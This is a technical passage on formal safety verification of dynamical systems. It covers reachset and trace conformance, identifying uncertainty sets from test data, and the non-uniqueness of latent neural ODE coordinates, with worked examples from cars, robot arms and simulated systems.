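Conformance is sufficient for transferring safety properties of outputs from the model to the real system. If a reachability tool proves that the model's outputs never enter a forbidden set B, the real outputs never enter B either, because they are a subset of the model's outputs.

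Reachset conformance is also necessary for every safety property to transfer from the model to the machine. If conformance fails, then for some input and time the machine can produce an output y that the model cannot. If the unsafe set B contains only y at that time, the model is safe but the machine is not. A particular safety property may still hold for both systems without conformance, but this is not guaranteed. Althoff (2023), in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023*, credits the theorem to a 2022 paper by Roehm, Rausch and Althoff. Liu (2024), in *Modeling and Identification for Formally Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, uses the relation to verify that robots working near people avoid collisions and keep contact forces within limits.

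### Trace conformance

A stricter relation, trace conformance, requires every complete output trajectory of the machine to be a possible trajectory of the model. Roehm and colleagues show the difference with a system equivalent to the mass on a spring of stiffness 1 N/m. The mass oscillates with an amplitude of 0.5 m and may start at any point of its cycle, so at any given time its position can be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 m. The model is a mass that stays still somewhere between −1 and 1 m. The model's range of positions always contains the range of the oscillating mass, but the model fails trace conformance because none of its trajectories oscillate.

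The model is reachset conformant because its outputs at each time include those of the real mass. A proof that the model's position stays below 1.2 m therefore transfers to the real mass, even though the model gets the motion wrong. But the claim "the position never changes by more than 0.1 m" is true of every trajectory of the model and false of the real mass. This claim doesn't transfer because it compares positions at two times, and reachset conformance only transfers limits on the output at each separate time.

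Trace conformance would transfer such claims, but it is hard to test on a real machine. Althoff notes that infinitely many true trajectories could have produced the same noisy recording, so any check has to be approximate. According to Roehm and colleagues, requiring trace conformance also tends to produce bloated models. A simulation relation matches the internal states of the two systems, which is impossible when one of them is a machine known only through its sensors.

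### Finding the uncertainty sets

Lützow and Althoff (2025), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, compute the uncertainty that a model needs. In the simplest case, the user already has the model's equations. For a linear model

xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + B uₖ + wₖ,  yₖ = C xₖ + vₖ

the method works as follows:

1. Record a number of test cases, each with a planned input sequence and an estimated starting state. The user can run each test case several times, because disturbances and noise vary from run to run.
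2. Simulate each test case without any uncertainty, and subtract the simulated outputs from the recorded ones to obtain the deviations.
3. Choose a shape for each of three sets: X for errors in the starting state, W for disturbances and V for sensor errors. Each is a zonotope whose directions are fixed and whose size along each direction is an unknown scaling factor. The same sets apply to all test cases and time steps.
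4. Require every deviation at step k to lie in the set

   C Aᵏ X ⊕ C Aᵏ⁻¹ W ⊕ … ⊕ C W ⊕ V

   where ⊕ combines two sets by adding every element of one to every element of the other.
5. Among all scaling factors that meet this requirement, choose those that give the smallest reachable output sets. The cost adds up the widths of the boxes around these sets, over all time steps and test cases.

Without the last step, a large enough V would cover any recording, and the model would conform but be too vague for any useful proof. The conformance requirement and the objective are both linear in the scaling factors, so a linear program can find the best ones.

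To satisfy step 4, the program has to find, separately for each time step, a starting error, a sequence of disturbances and a sensor error that add up to the deviation at that step. The disturbances that explain the tenth reading may therefore conflict with those that explain the ninth. A consistent set can instead require one history to explain the whole recording.

For a nonlinear model, Lützow and Althoff linearise the equations along each simulated trajectory. The program omits the linearisation error, and the reachability tool adds it afterwards, which can only enlarge the reachable sets. Safety transfers only if the later proof uses the same reachability algorithm or a more conservative one.

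If some of the model's parameters are unknown, the method first fits them by minimising a lower bound on the cost, then computes the sets. If the equations are also unknown, it searches for formulas by genetic programming, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate formulas and keeps the better ones. Lützow and Althoff note that a neural network could replace these formulas. Their formulas use delay coordinates and recent inputs, so the user doesn't need to estimate a hidden starting state.

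The speed of a conformance test depends on how the program describes the sets. In a 2024 preprint, Lützow and Althoff timed tests on a simulated chain of water tanks. With ten test cases, three sensors and 40 time steps, the program took more than 600 seconds when it described each set by its flat faces and 1.61 seconds when it used generating vectors. It took 8.53 seconds with generating vectors for 100 sensors and four time steps.

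### Different models with the same outputs

The method has to divide the deviations between disturbance, sensor error and starting error, and the recordings may not determine how. Take the system

xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ + wₖ,  yₖ = xₖ + vₖ

with a predicted output of zero. In some runs every reading is 0.1, and in others every reading is −0.1. If the starting error, disturbance and sensor error are at most α_x, α_w and α_v, the outputs at step k can be anywhere within

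0.9ᵏ α_x + 10(1 − 0.9ᵏ) α_w + α_v

of zero. This has to be at least 0.1 at every step. All the models below achieve exactly 0.1:

| Model | Starting error | Disturbance | Sensor error | True state when the reading is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensor | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Disturbed system | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mixture | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the disturbed system, the state stays at its initial value of 0.1 because a constant disturbance of 0.01 offsets the tenth of its value it would otherwise lose at each step. The three models have identical reachable outputs and therefore the same objective value, so the linear program has no basis for choosing between them. If the machine is unsafe when its true state exceeds 0.08, the first and third models can be used to prove it safe, but the second cannot.

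More varied data would not necessarily help. Suppose the readings alternate between 0.1 and −0.1. With a perfect sensor, each drop would need a disturbance of −0.19, nineteen times the limit in the second model. That model could never produce such a recording, so a trace check would reject the model, but it still passes the test because each reading on its own is within its reachable outputs.

The noisy-sensor and disturbed-system models also have different reachable outputs once a controller reacts to the readings. If an input uₖ is added to the first equation, the reachable outputs are still the same for any input sequence fixed in advance, but they differ when the controller applies uₖ = −0.5yₖ. In the noisy-sensor model, the controller feeds sensor errors into the motion, so the second reading can be as large as 0.15 and the limit for later readings rises towards 0.183. In the disturbed-system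 model, the second reading is at most 0.05 and the limit for later readings falls towards 0.017. Someone using the disturbed-system model could therefore prove an output limit that a machine with a noisy sensor would exceed.

If a safety claim covers the controller, the test cases need to include it too. Althoff does this when he compares a simple car model with a detailed one that has 29 state variables. The same controller steers both models, using readings that contain sensor errors.

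To determine where the true state is, the user needs information about the sensor from outside these tests, such as a calibration against a more accurate instrument. Althoff notes that the user can fix one or two of the three sets in advance. If the sensor error in the example is known to be at most 0.02, the program must assign the rest of the deviation to the starting error and the disturbance. As with the conformal regions earlier, the user can also add the sensor limit to a limit on the readings. If every reading is within 0.1 of zero, the true state is within 0.12 of zero, however the model divides the deviation.

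| Claim about the machine | What it requires besides reachset conformance |
|---|---|
| A sensor reading stays below a limit | Nothing |
| The measured quantity itself stays below a limit | An independent limit on the sensor error |
| A hidden variable stays below a limit | A limit on the sensor error, and trusted equations that relate the variable to the readings closely enough to bound it |
| The reading never changes by more than a given amount between two steps | Trace conformance, or a separate test of the change itself |

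### Simulated systems, a car and a robot arm

Lützow and Althoff tested their methods on four simulated systems: a pedestrian model in two mathematical forms, the Lorenz system and a nonlinear input–output model. For the methods that start from known equations, they generated 100 test suites per system, each with 20 test cases of ten runs each. The table shows cost relative to that of the true model with its true uncertainty sets, averaged over the suites that did not fail. A suite counted as a failure if the method found no conformant model or if this relative cost exceeded 100. The figures are from their preprint.

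| What the method had to find | Relative cost | Failures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sets only | 1.00 | 0% | 0.09 s |
| Sets for additive sensor error only | 1.88 | 0% | 0.10 s |
| Parameters, then sets | 1.02 | 4% | 12.6 s |
| Formulas by ordinary genetic programming, then sets | 12.68 | 29.6% | 181 s |
| Formulas chosen partly for small reachable sets, then sets | 6.53 | 0.12% | 220 s |

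The perfect score in the first row depends on correct equations and correct directions for the zonotopes. The last two rows are more relevant to learned models, but cover only the two nonlinear systems. Formulas with small prediction errors in training sometimes had reachable sets that grew uncontrollably. One possible cause is division by a quantity that comes close to zero only for inputs missing from the training data. A reachability calculation covers a range of inputs, so it is much more likely to include such a case. Lützow and Althoff therefore spent the last five of 100 generations selecting formulas by the size of their conformant reachable sets, which removed almost all the failures.

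The researchers also used recordings from EDGAR, an automated car. The model's five state variables are two position coordinates, the steering angle, the speed and the heading. Sensors measured all of them except the heading, whose initial value the researchers estimated from two successive positions. From 84 test cases of six time steps each, the method found limits of 2.82 and 1.84 on the sensor errors in the two position coordinates (presumably in metres) and 0.79 on the error in speed. The limits on the disturbances in the corresponding rates of change were only 0.03, 0.02 and 0.06.

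Lützow and Althoff conclude that the measurement uncertainty is large. They may be right, because a small disturbance cannot move a car by metres within a few time steps. But their uncertainty sets are the ones that minimized the program's objective while covering the deviations, so they cannot replace sensor calibration. A few extreme readings can also determine these sets.

On 304 further test cases of ten steps each, 98.9% of the measurements were inside the reachable sets. When the method also estimated three of the car's parameters, 93.6% were inside. Enlarging the uncertainty sets by a factor of 1.2 raised these figures to 99.2% and 97.6%, and a factor of 3 raised both to 100%. Lützow and Althoff attribute the need for such a large factor to outliers. A user who chooses the factor using the validation data needs fresh data to test the enlarged model.

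For a robot arm with six joints, the Schunk LWA 4P, Althoff reports a study with 152 test suites. In each, the researchers applied the same sequence of motor torques 15 times from the same starting state, for up to five seconds. The method searched for intervals, one variable at a time, that were just large enough for the model to cover the recordings. Some of the results were:

| Joint | Starting position (rad) | Starting velocity (rad/s) | Torque disturbance (Nm) |
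|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0030 to 0.0030 | −0.032 to 1.214 | −2.72 to 3.60 |
| 2 | −0.0017 to 0.0017 | −0.659 to 0.255 | −2.32 to 7.16 |
| 3 | −0.0025 to 0.0025 | −0.015 to 0.046 | −6.88 to 2.63 |
| 6 | −0.0063 to 0.0063 | −0.077 to 0.077 | −1.01 to 1.01 |

The torque intervals for joints 2 and 3 are far from symmetric, which suggests a systematic error in the model, such as inaccurate friction, as well as random disturbances. The velocity interval for joint 1 is surprisingly wide for runs that repeat the same starting state, and may reflect errors in the model or in the estimated velocity rather than real differences in how the arm started. The model can still conform to the recordings, but an engineer should not treat the intervals as measurements of the arm's physical properties.

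### What a finite number of tests can establish

A single reading can show that a model does not conform. Suppose a model predicts that the true position is within 0.1 of zero, and the sensor error is at most 0.02. A reading of 0.13 means that the true position is at least 0.11, so the model is wrong. A reading of 0.07 means that the true position is between 0.05 and 0.09, as predicted. A reading of 0.11 is inconclusive, because the true position could be on either side of the limit.

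Reachability tools usually cannot compute the model's reachable set exactly, so a sound refutation must use a larger set that contains it, and a sound confirmation must use a smaller set inside it. Roehm and colleagues prove that a reading refutes conformance if every true output that could have produced the reading lies outside the larger set. Like the earlier bounds, the proof requires a valid limit on the sensor error.

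No number of successful tests can prove conformance, because the definition covers every input, starting state and disturbance, and the next run could produce an output outside the model's set. This is a serious objection to the claim that safety transfers to the real machine. Lützow and Althoff, who developed the method, accept it and guarantee conformance only for the recordings used in identification. They point to good results on unseen data and plan to derive probabilistic guarantees, possibly with the scenario approach, which bounds the chance that a new sample violates a solution found from earlier samples.

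Althoff replies that nobody can compute the reachable set of a real machine, so checking samples is the best available option. He considers such checks one of the most systematic ways to obtain a trustworthy model. Conformance between two models can be proved, because a tool can compute both reachable sets and show that one contains the other. A user could in principle prove this way that a learned model covers a detailed simulator, but the simulator would still need testing against the machine.

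Tests are more informative if they include conditions that were not used to build the model. For an electronic low-pass filter, Althoff used constant inputs of 3 and 4 volts and sine waves of 1 and 100 Hz to find the uncertainty sets. The resulting models also covered measurements from the real circuit at a constant 4.5 volts and with a 10 Hz sine wave. This supports the model for similar inputs, but two test signals are weak evidence that it covers other inputs.

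Suppose a user fixes the model, then draws n new test runs independently from the conditions in which the machine will operate, and every reading falls inside the predicted sets. With 95% confidence, the probability that a future run fails is then at most about 3/n. For 304 runs, this bound is about 1%. Showing that fewer than one run in a million fails would take about three million runs without a failure, and the result would hold only while the operating conditions stayed the same.

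## What data can and cannot determine about latent dynamics

A conformance test compares a model's outputs with sensor readings but does not check the model's internal variables. A latent model learns these variables during training, and no sensor measures them. Many different sets of internal variables can explain the same recording equally well, so an error bound in latent coordinates may mean very little.

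### How a latent ODE works

*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the latent ODE, a neural ODE whose state is a vector z that an encoder computes from measurements. It works in five steps:

1. The encoder takes in the readings y₀, …, y_N and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of the starting latent state z₀. These define a normal distribution q(z₀).
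2. A starting state drawn from q determines the whole latent trajectory through dz/dt = G(z), where G is a neural network.
3. The decoder d, another network, turns each latent state into a predicted reading d(z(t)).
4. A noise model gives the probability of the actual reading when the prediction is d(z(t)). A common choice is an independent normal error for each reading.
5. Training adjusts all the networks together to maximise the evidence lower bound:

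E_q[Σ log p(yₖ | z(tₖ))] − KL(q(z₀) ‖ p(z₀))

The first term rewards predictions close to the readings. The second penalises the difference between q and a distribution p chosen in advance, usually a standard normal.

The original encoder was a recurrent network that processed the recording backwards. Rubanova, Chen and Duvenaud (*Latent ODEs for Irregularly-Sampled Time Series*, 2019) replaced it with an encoder whose internal state follows its own differential equation between readings, which suits data with irregular gaps.

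Chen and colleagues tested the model on 1000 noisy two-dimensional spirals. Given 30 of the 100 readings from each spiral, it predicted later points with a root-mean-square error of 0.164, compared with 0.394 for an ordinary recurrent network. The latent state had four coordinates, although each spiral has only two. Rubanova and colleagues used 15 latent coordinates for 14-dimensional data from a simulated hopping robot. The training objective does not require any of these latent coordinates to represent a position or a velocity.

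Rubanova and colleagues list the distribution q as an advantage of the model because it explicitly measures uncertainty about the latent state. However, q covers only uncertainty about the initial state, z₀. Once z₀ is known, the model allows for no disturbance and no error in G, so the width of q does not bound the model's error.

### Why the latent coordinates are not unique

Let φ be any smooth, invertible map of the latent space whose inverse is also smooth. Mathematicians call such a map a diffeomorphism. From any latent ODE we can build a second one with the coordinates z̃ = φ(z):

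- The new encoder draws z₀ as before and outputs φ(z₀).
- The new dynamics are G̃(z̃) = J(z) G(z), where z = φ⁻¹(z̃) and J is the matrix of partial derivatives of φ.
- The new decoder is d̃(z̃) = d(φ⁻¹(z̃)).

If z(t) solves the first equation, the chain rule gives

d/dt φ(z(t)) = J(z(t)) G(z(t)) = G̃(φ(z(t)))

so φ(z(t)) solves the second. Its decoded value is d(φ⁻¹(φ(z(t)))) = d(z(t)). The two models therefore predict the same readings at all times, and no recording can favour one over the other.

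For example, a model might have the latent dynamics dz/dt = −z and a decoder that outputs z as a position in metres. Changing the latent variable to z̃ = sinh z gives a more complicated equation, dz̃/dt = −√(1 + z̃²) arsinh z̃, and the decoder becomes arsinh z̃.

| Property | Original model | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted position 1 s after starting at 2 m | 0.74 m | 0.74 m |
| Position at equilibrium | 0 m | 0 m |
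| Decay rate near equilibrium | 1 per second | 1 per second |
| Latent distance between 0 m and 1 m | 1 | 1.2 |
| Latent distance between 5 m and 6 m | 1 | 127.5 |

The first three rows agree for any φ. G̃ is zero exactly where G is zero, so equilibria correspond to equilibria. At an equilibrium, the matrix of the linearised equation changes from M to JMJ⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues, so stability, decay rates and the frequencies of small oscillations are also preserved. Distances, angles, the directions of the axes and the physical meaning of individual coordinates are not preserved.

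φ maps the first model's exact reachable set onto the second's, so both models reach the same outputs. A tool that encloses these sets in boxes can still prove one model safe and fail to prove the other safe, because φ may bend a box into a shape that another box encloses only loosely.

The fixed distribution p(z₀) removes some of this freedom, but rotating the axes leaves both a standard normal distribution and all predictions unchanged. *Learning Individual Dynamics from Sparse Cross-Sectional Snapshots* (2026) uses an encoder that gradually transforms the distribution of the readings into a standard normal. According to its analysis, the only remaining changes preserve distances, as rotations do. This result depends on the encoder, because a normal distribution alone also permits other changes, such as turning each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. Even with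 fixed distances, the unit of length comes from the spread of the training data and has no fixed value in metres.

### A small latent error can be a large physical error

The camera example in the first section showed that rescaling the latent coordinates can shrink a latent error without improving the model. The physical error stays the same. Suppose a latent model's prediction misses the encoded next reading by 0.02, and one latent unit corresponds to 1 m. Multiplying all latent coordinates by 0.01 and adjusting the networks to match gives:

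| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Latent residual | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Metres per latent unit | 1 | 100 |
| Error in predicted position | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |

To convert a latent error into physical units, we need the decoder's Lipschitz constant L_d:

‖d(z) − d(z′)‖ ≤ L_d ‖z − z′‖

Rescaling multiplies L_d by 100 and divides the latent distance by 100, so the right-hand side stays the same.

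This matters in training as well as verification. Some methods penalise the latent residual directly, and a network can reduce that penalty just by shrinking its coordinates. An encoder that maps every reading to the same point has zero latent residual. The evidence lower bound avoids this problem because its first term compares predictions with actual readings.

Dividing the residual by the spread of the latent states removes the overall scale but not uneven stretching. In the sinh example, a latent error of 0.1 corresponds to an error of about 0.1 m near the origin and 1.3 mm near 5 m. Converting latent error to metres therefore requires a value of L_d that holds over the whole reachable set. The result is only a distance between two decoded readings. A bound on the physical state also requires a limit on the conjugacy error, the gap between the encoded true motion and the latent prediction.

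### How varied data can fix the axes

Data from different operating conditions can rule out many changes of coordinates. Suppose a robot on smooth ground has two independent latent variables, both normally distributed with variance 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables with the same distribution, so data from smooth ground alone cannot determine which pair is right.

On rough ground, the first variable has variance 4 and the second still has variance 1. The rotated variables then have a covariance of size 1.5, which rules out the rotation if the model requires independent variables in both conditions. If rough ground doubled both variances instead, the rotated variables would still be independent and the extra data would not rule out the rotation.

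Under some conditions, ideal data determine the latent variables up to their order, scale and zero point. *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (2026) proves this for latent Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes under two levels of random forcing, provided the ratio between the two levels is different for each coordinate. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) obtains the same result using experiments that intervene on particular latent variables.

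Assuming that the equations are simple can also narrow the choice of latent variables. *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning* (2026) assumes that the encoder has already separated the true variables, and that they obey polynomial equations with few terms. Each variable is then determined up to a power and a scale. For instance, if z is positive and dz/dt = −z, then w = z³ obeys dw/dt = −3w, which is just as simple.

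If only the scale and zero point are missing, a user needs two known values of each variable to restore physical units, such as two positions measured with a ruler. If the learned coordinate is instead an unknown invertible function of the true one, the user needs reference measurements across the whole range and an assumption about how the function behaves between them.

### States, transition functions and parameters

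Ye, Piya and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-iLaD*, separate three questions about a latent model that fits its data perfectly:

- Does each latent coordinate correspond to one true state variable?
- After matching the coordinates, is the learned transition function, which computes the next state, also correct?
- Do the learned parameters of a particular machine, such as its mass or damping, correspond to the true ones?

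A model can recover the latent states correctly and still have the wrong transition function and parameters. When the whole recording is available, the encoder can compute each latent state from the readings, so a wrong transition function does little harm. Predictions beyond the recording depend on the transition function and the parameters, and a reachability proof consists entirely of such predictions.

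### Recovering states and transitions

Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying latent state transition in non-linear dynamical systems*, study a system with a random disturbance s:

zₖ₊₁ = f(zₖ, sₖ₊₁),  yₖ = g(zₖ)

Their main assumptions are:

- The learned model reproduces the distribution of the readings exactly, which in general takes unlimited data.
- The readings contain no noise, and different latent states always give different readings. In mathematical terms, g is injective.
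- Each latent coordinate has its own disturbance, and the old and new states together determine the disturbances.
- The disturbances are independent of one another and of the previous state, given an auxiliary variable such as the weather during a drone flight.
- This auxiliary variable changes the distributions of the states and disturbances in enough different ways. With K latent coordinates, it must take at least 2K suitable values.

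The first theorem, from earlier work by Yao and colleagues, holds under slightly weaker assumptions. It shows that the data determine the latent states up to their order and an invertible function of each coordinate, so a learned coordinate could still be the cube of a position, for example. The second theorem extends the result to the disturbances and the transition function f.

The first test used simulated data with eight latent coordinates and 20 environments. The researchers scored each method by matching each learned coordinate with a true one and averaging the correlations. The new method scored 0.95 for the states but only 0.66 for the disturbances, compared with 0.89 and 0.26 for the best competing method. On videos of a simulated cart with a swinging pole, the new method scored 0.95 for the states during the training period and 0.93 for the eight steps after it.

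A learned coordinate that has a correlation of 0.95 with a true variable can still give imprecise estimates of it. If ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two, the best straight-line conversion has a root-mean-square error of √(1 − ρ²) standard deviations of the true variable. For ρ = 0.95 this is 0.31, so if a cart's position has a standard deviation of 1 m, the estimate would typically be off by 31 cm. For ρ = 0.99, the error is still 14 cm. These are average errors, and a safety proof needs a bound on the worst-case error.

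The cart videos used for training had gravity settings from 5 to 40. At a setting of 90, the correlation fell to between 0.60 and 0.65. Retraining on 50 sequences from the new setting improved it by about 25%.

### Hidden causes in a linear system

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiability Analysis of Linear ODE Systems with Hidden Confounders*, ask what one perfect recording reveals when hidden variables drive the measured ones. With m for the measured variables and c for the hidden ones, the system is

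dm/dt = A m + B c,  dc/dt = G c

The hidden variables influence one another in a fixed order without loops, and the measured variables do not influence them.

One example compares two systems, each with two measured and two hidden variables that all start at 1. In both systems, the hidden variables add equally to the growth rates of the two measured variables. Each measured variable also drives its own growth in the first system and the other's growth in the second. Since the two measured variables are always equal, the systems produce identical trajectories. But if an engineer holds one measured variable at 1, the other becomes 4eᵗ − t − 3 in the first system and t²/2 + 3t + 1 in the second. After two time units these are 24.6 and 9, so only the second system would still be within a safety limit of 10.

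Wang and colleagues prove exactly when one complete, error-free trajectory avoids this problem. With d measured and p hidden variables, define

γ = Aᵖ m₀ + Σ Aᵖ⁻¹⁻ʲ B Gʲ c₀, summed over j from 0 to p − 1

The trajectory determines m₀, A and the products Bc₀, BGc₀, …, BGᵖ⁻¹c₀ if and only if the vectors γ, Aγ, …, Aᵈ⁻¹γ are linearly independent. In the example, A is the identity matrix for the first system, so Aγ = γ and the condition fails.

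Even when the condition holds, B, G and c₀ remain unknown individually. Doubling c₀ and halving B leaves every product unchanged, which is the rescaling problem again. If the user can choose the hidden starting values, p suitable experiments from linearly independent starting values make B and G identifiable too. Wang and colleagues give the example of a chemical reaction in which the chemist sets some concentrations at the start but cannot measure them during the reaction.

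They also simulated systems with three measured and three hidden variables. The table shows the mean squared error in A from a single trajectory:

| Readings | Condition holds | Condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00006 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.00004 | 0.037 |
| 500 | 0.00003 | 0.046 |

More readings do not reliably help when the condition fails. The good results may not hold in practice, because the data contained no noise and the search started within 0.1 of the true parameter values, which a real user would not know.

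The researchers have since corrected their overly broad claims about sampled data. The new version requires at least d + p + 1 readings, equally spaced at intervals of Δ, and excludes oscillations of π/Δ radians per second or faster. Without this limit, a fast oscillation can give exactly the same readings as a slow one. For example, if a sensor reads position once a second, it can record the same values for a mass that oscillates at 1 radian per second and one on a much stiffer spring that oscillates at 1 + 2π, or about 7.28, radians per second.

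### Recovering the parameters of a machine

Ye and colleagues assume the user has several recordings from each of many environments, such as pendulums with different damping. Their model, Meta-iLaD, infers an environment's parameters from a few of its recordings and uses them in a latent neural ODE to predict another recording from the same environment.

One theorem shows that the data determine the parameters up to order, scale and zero point. The recordings can contain additive sensor noise, but different starting states and parameters must produce different noise-free recordings. For d parameters, the theorem also requires at least 2d + 1 environments that vary enough. A second theorem shows that data from at least 2m + 1 suitable environments determine the m latent coordinates up to order and an invertible function of each. Together, the theorems show that the data determine the transition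 function up to the same kinds of changes.

The experiments compared Meta-iLaD with the method of Hızlı and colleagues on simulated videos. The errors are mean squared errors in the images, and the correlations are for the inferred parameters when the whole recording was available:

| System | Method | Reconstruction error | Parameter correlation | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Meta-iLaD | 0.358 | 0.98 | 0.356 |
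| Pendulum | Hızlı and colleagues | 0.378 | 0.04 | 12.6 |
| Cart with pole | Meta-iLaD | 0.268 | 0.99 | 0.269 |
| Cart with pole | Hızlı and colleagues | 0.362 | 0.90 | 1.52 |

On the pendulum, both methods reconstructed the videos about equally well and recovered the latent states with correlations of at least 0.98. Only the prediction test revealed the wrong parameters. The comparison is not entirely even, since Ye and colleagues had to write their own version of the older method, which infers disturbances instead of physical parameters. But it shows that low reconstruction error is poor evidence that the learned dynamics are correct.

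For pendulums with parameters outside the training range, Meta-iLaD's parameter correlation was still 0.97, although its prediction error rose to 0.589. On 62 motion-capture recordings of five people walking, the prediction error was 19.5 for people in the training data and 78.7 for a person left out. The true latent variables are unknown for these recordings, so the errors cannot show whether the model recovered them.

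### Do real sensors meet the assumptions?

Real readings contain noise, which the theorems of Hızlı and colleagues and Wang and colleagues exclude. Ye and colleagues allow noise with a known distribution in their first theorem because it blurs the distribution of the readings in a known way. With unlimited data, one can therefore recover the distribution of noise-free readings over many recordings, but not the noise-free value of any single reading. A user could know the latent model perfectly and still be unsure of the machine's present state. In their second theorem, Ye and colleagues apply the inverse of the decoder directly to the reading, which treats the reading as exact.

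With a camera, the map from states to readings may not be injective, because a single image of a cart and pole, for example, does not show their velocities. Treating several successive images as one reading may make the map injective if the system is observable. The practical algorithms do use several images, but a theorem that assumes a single reading determines the state does not automatically cover them.

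The required variety is also hard to obtain. The cart has four state variables, so the theorem of Hızlı and colleagues requires at least eight values of the auxiliary variable. If that variable is the gravity setting, the training data had only five. By the count of Ye and colleagues, five walkers are enough for at most two latent coordinates. Someone with a single robot would have to create the variety, for instance by using different loads and surfaces, and those changes would have to affect the latent variables in sufficiently different ways.

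Mechanical systems don't fit the assumption of separate disturbances well. Over a time step Δ, a constant force w on a 1 kg mass changes its velocity by wΔ and its position by an extra wΔ²/2, so one disturbance acts on two coordinates. The cart in the videos has four state variables but only one random input, a push to the left or right. The method's good results on the cart suggest that it can work outside its assumptions, but the theorem does not explain them.

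All these theorems apply only to models that match the ideal data exactly. They do not bound the error in the latent states when the match is approximate, as it always is with finite data. Training may also fail to find the right model. When Ye and colleagues left out a warm-up phase that trains the encoder to reconstruct recordings, the correlation for the pendulum's latent states dropped from 1.00 to 0.26. The theorem applies to the same model with or without the warm-up.

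### When only the output matters

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the safety limit concerns an output. Changing the latent coordinates leaves every predicted output the same, so a proof that the predicted distance to a wall stays above 1 m holds in any coordinate system, even if the latent axes have no physical meaning. Wendland and colleagues take a similar position on predicting treatment effects. They require the history of outcomes and treatments to determine the latent state, which standard latent neural ODEs do not guarantee, but the state's coordinates need no medical meaning.

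The results of Wang and colleagues support this reply for measured variables. Knowing A and the products Bc₀, BGc₀ and so on is enough to predict the effect of an engineer's intervention on those variables, even though B, G and c₀ remain unknown. However, the products are specific to one recording, because the hidden variables may start from different values in the next run. A proof about future runs therefore needs bounds on the products. The user can state these bounds in the units of the measured variables.

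The reply fails for models that agree on the recorded data but differ elsewhere. The two systems in which the second variable reaches 24.6 and 9 after two time units agree only while the two measured variables are equal, so they are not the same system in different coordinates. A recording with unequal starting values would distinguish them. Until someone makes that recording, a good fit does not justify a claim about the output under a new controller.

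A limit on a hidden variable is harder to verify because different values of the variable can produce the same output, as in the earlier example of three systems with identical readings. More recordings from the same sensor may not help. When a chemist sets the starting concentrations, those known amounts fix the scale of the hidden variables. Once the experiments have determined G, the equation dc/dt = G c gives the later concentrations in physical units.

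## From a reachable set in latent space to physical states

Most safety limits concern the physical state, such as a robot's distance from a person or the swing of a load under a drone. Suppose a reachability tool has computed a set R̄ of latent states and found nothing unsafe in it. We write E(x) for the latent state that the encoder computes for the physical state x when the sensors make no error. To conclude that the machine itself is safe, a user needs four premises:

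1. The starting latent set contains E(x) for every physical state x in which the machine may start, whatever the sensor noise at that moment.
2. The conjugacy error, the gap between the encoded true motion and the latent model's prediction, is at most γ at every physical state the machine visits.
3. R̄ allows for an error of size γ at every instant.
4. The encoder maps no unsafe physical state into R̄.

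The encoded motion begins in the starting set by premise 1 and stays in R̄ by premises 2 and 3. If the machine reached an unsafe state x, E(x) would be in R̄, which premise 4 rules out. If any premise fails, the machine can reach an unsafe state even if the proof about the latent model is correct.

### Conjugacy error

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, define the conjugacy error in two ways. Let f(x) be the machine's rate of change with its controller running, and G(z) the latent model's rate of change with the same controller. The forward error is at most γ on a region D if

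‖E′(x) f(x) − G(E(x))‖ ≤ γ for every x in D

Here E′(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the encoder, which converts a physical rate of change into a latent one. The backward error compares the two rates in physical space:

‖f(x) − E′(x)⁺ G(E(x))‖ ≤ γ for every x in D

If E′(x) has full row rank, its pseudo-inverse E′(x)⁺ converts a latent rate into the smallest physical rate that would produce it. In discrete time, the forward error is the distance between the encoding of the true next state and the latent model's prediction of it.

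The two can differ a lot. Take a system with two state variables:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 0.1x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₂

The encoder keeps only x₁, and the latent model is dz/dt = −z. The forward error is 0.1|x₂|, so it is at most 0.1 when |x₂| ≤ 1. The backward error also includes the motion of x₂ and reaches about 1.005. More training cannot reduce the forward bound below 0.1, because x₂ can be 1 or −1 at the same value of x₁.

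The four premises need only the forward error, but the backward error has the advantage of being measured in physical units, so rescaling the latent coordinates does not change it.

### Enlarging the latent set

Suppose the latent model starts at exactly E(x) and then runs without correction. Its distance from the encoded true motion grows for two reasons: the conjugacy error adds up to γ per second, and the model itself can drive nearby latent states apart. If L_G is the Lipschitz constant of G, the latent error after t seconds is at most

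(γ/L_G)(e^(L_G t) − 1)

With γ = 0.02, L_G = 1 and t = 2, this is 0.02 × 6.39, or 0.128.

The formula is often too pessimistic because it assumes that the model's trajectories separate as fast as its Lipschitz constant allows. The model dz/dt = −z also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its trajectories converge. When a reachability tool adds an unknown term of size up to 0.02 to this equation, it finds a latent error of at most 0.017 after two seconds, and never more than 0.02. Giving γ to the tool as a disturbance is therefore usually better than using the formula to enlarge the finished set.

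### Preimages and decoded sets

There are two ways to translate R̄ into physical states. The preimage contains every physical state whose encoding lies in R̄:

E⁻¹(R̄) = { x : E(x) ∈ R̄ }

The decoded set contains the one physical state that the decoder d returns for each latent state:

d(R̄) = { d(z) : z ∈ R̄ }

In the example above, suppose the decoder returns (z, 0), R̄ is the interval from 0 to 1, and the machine is unsafe when x₂ exceeds 0.5. Every decoded state has x₂ = 0, so the decoded set looks safe. The preimage contains every state with x₁ between 0 and 1, whatever the value of x₂, so it includes unsafe states such as (0.5, 0.8). If the first three premises hold, the machine's true state must be in the preimage, but it may be outside the decoded set.

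Lutkus and colleagues build the preimage reading into their definition of the induced latent safe set:

S_z = { z : no unsafe physical state x has E(x) = z }

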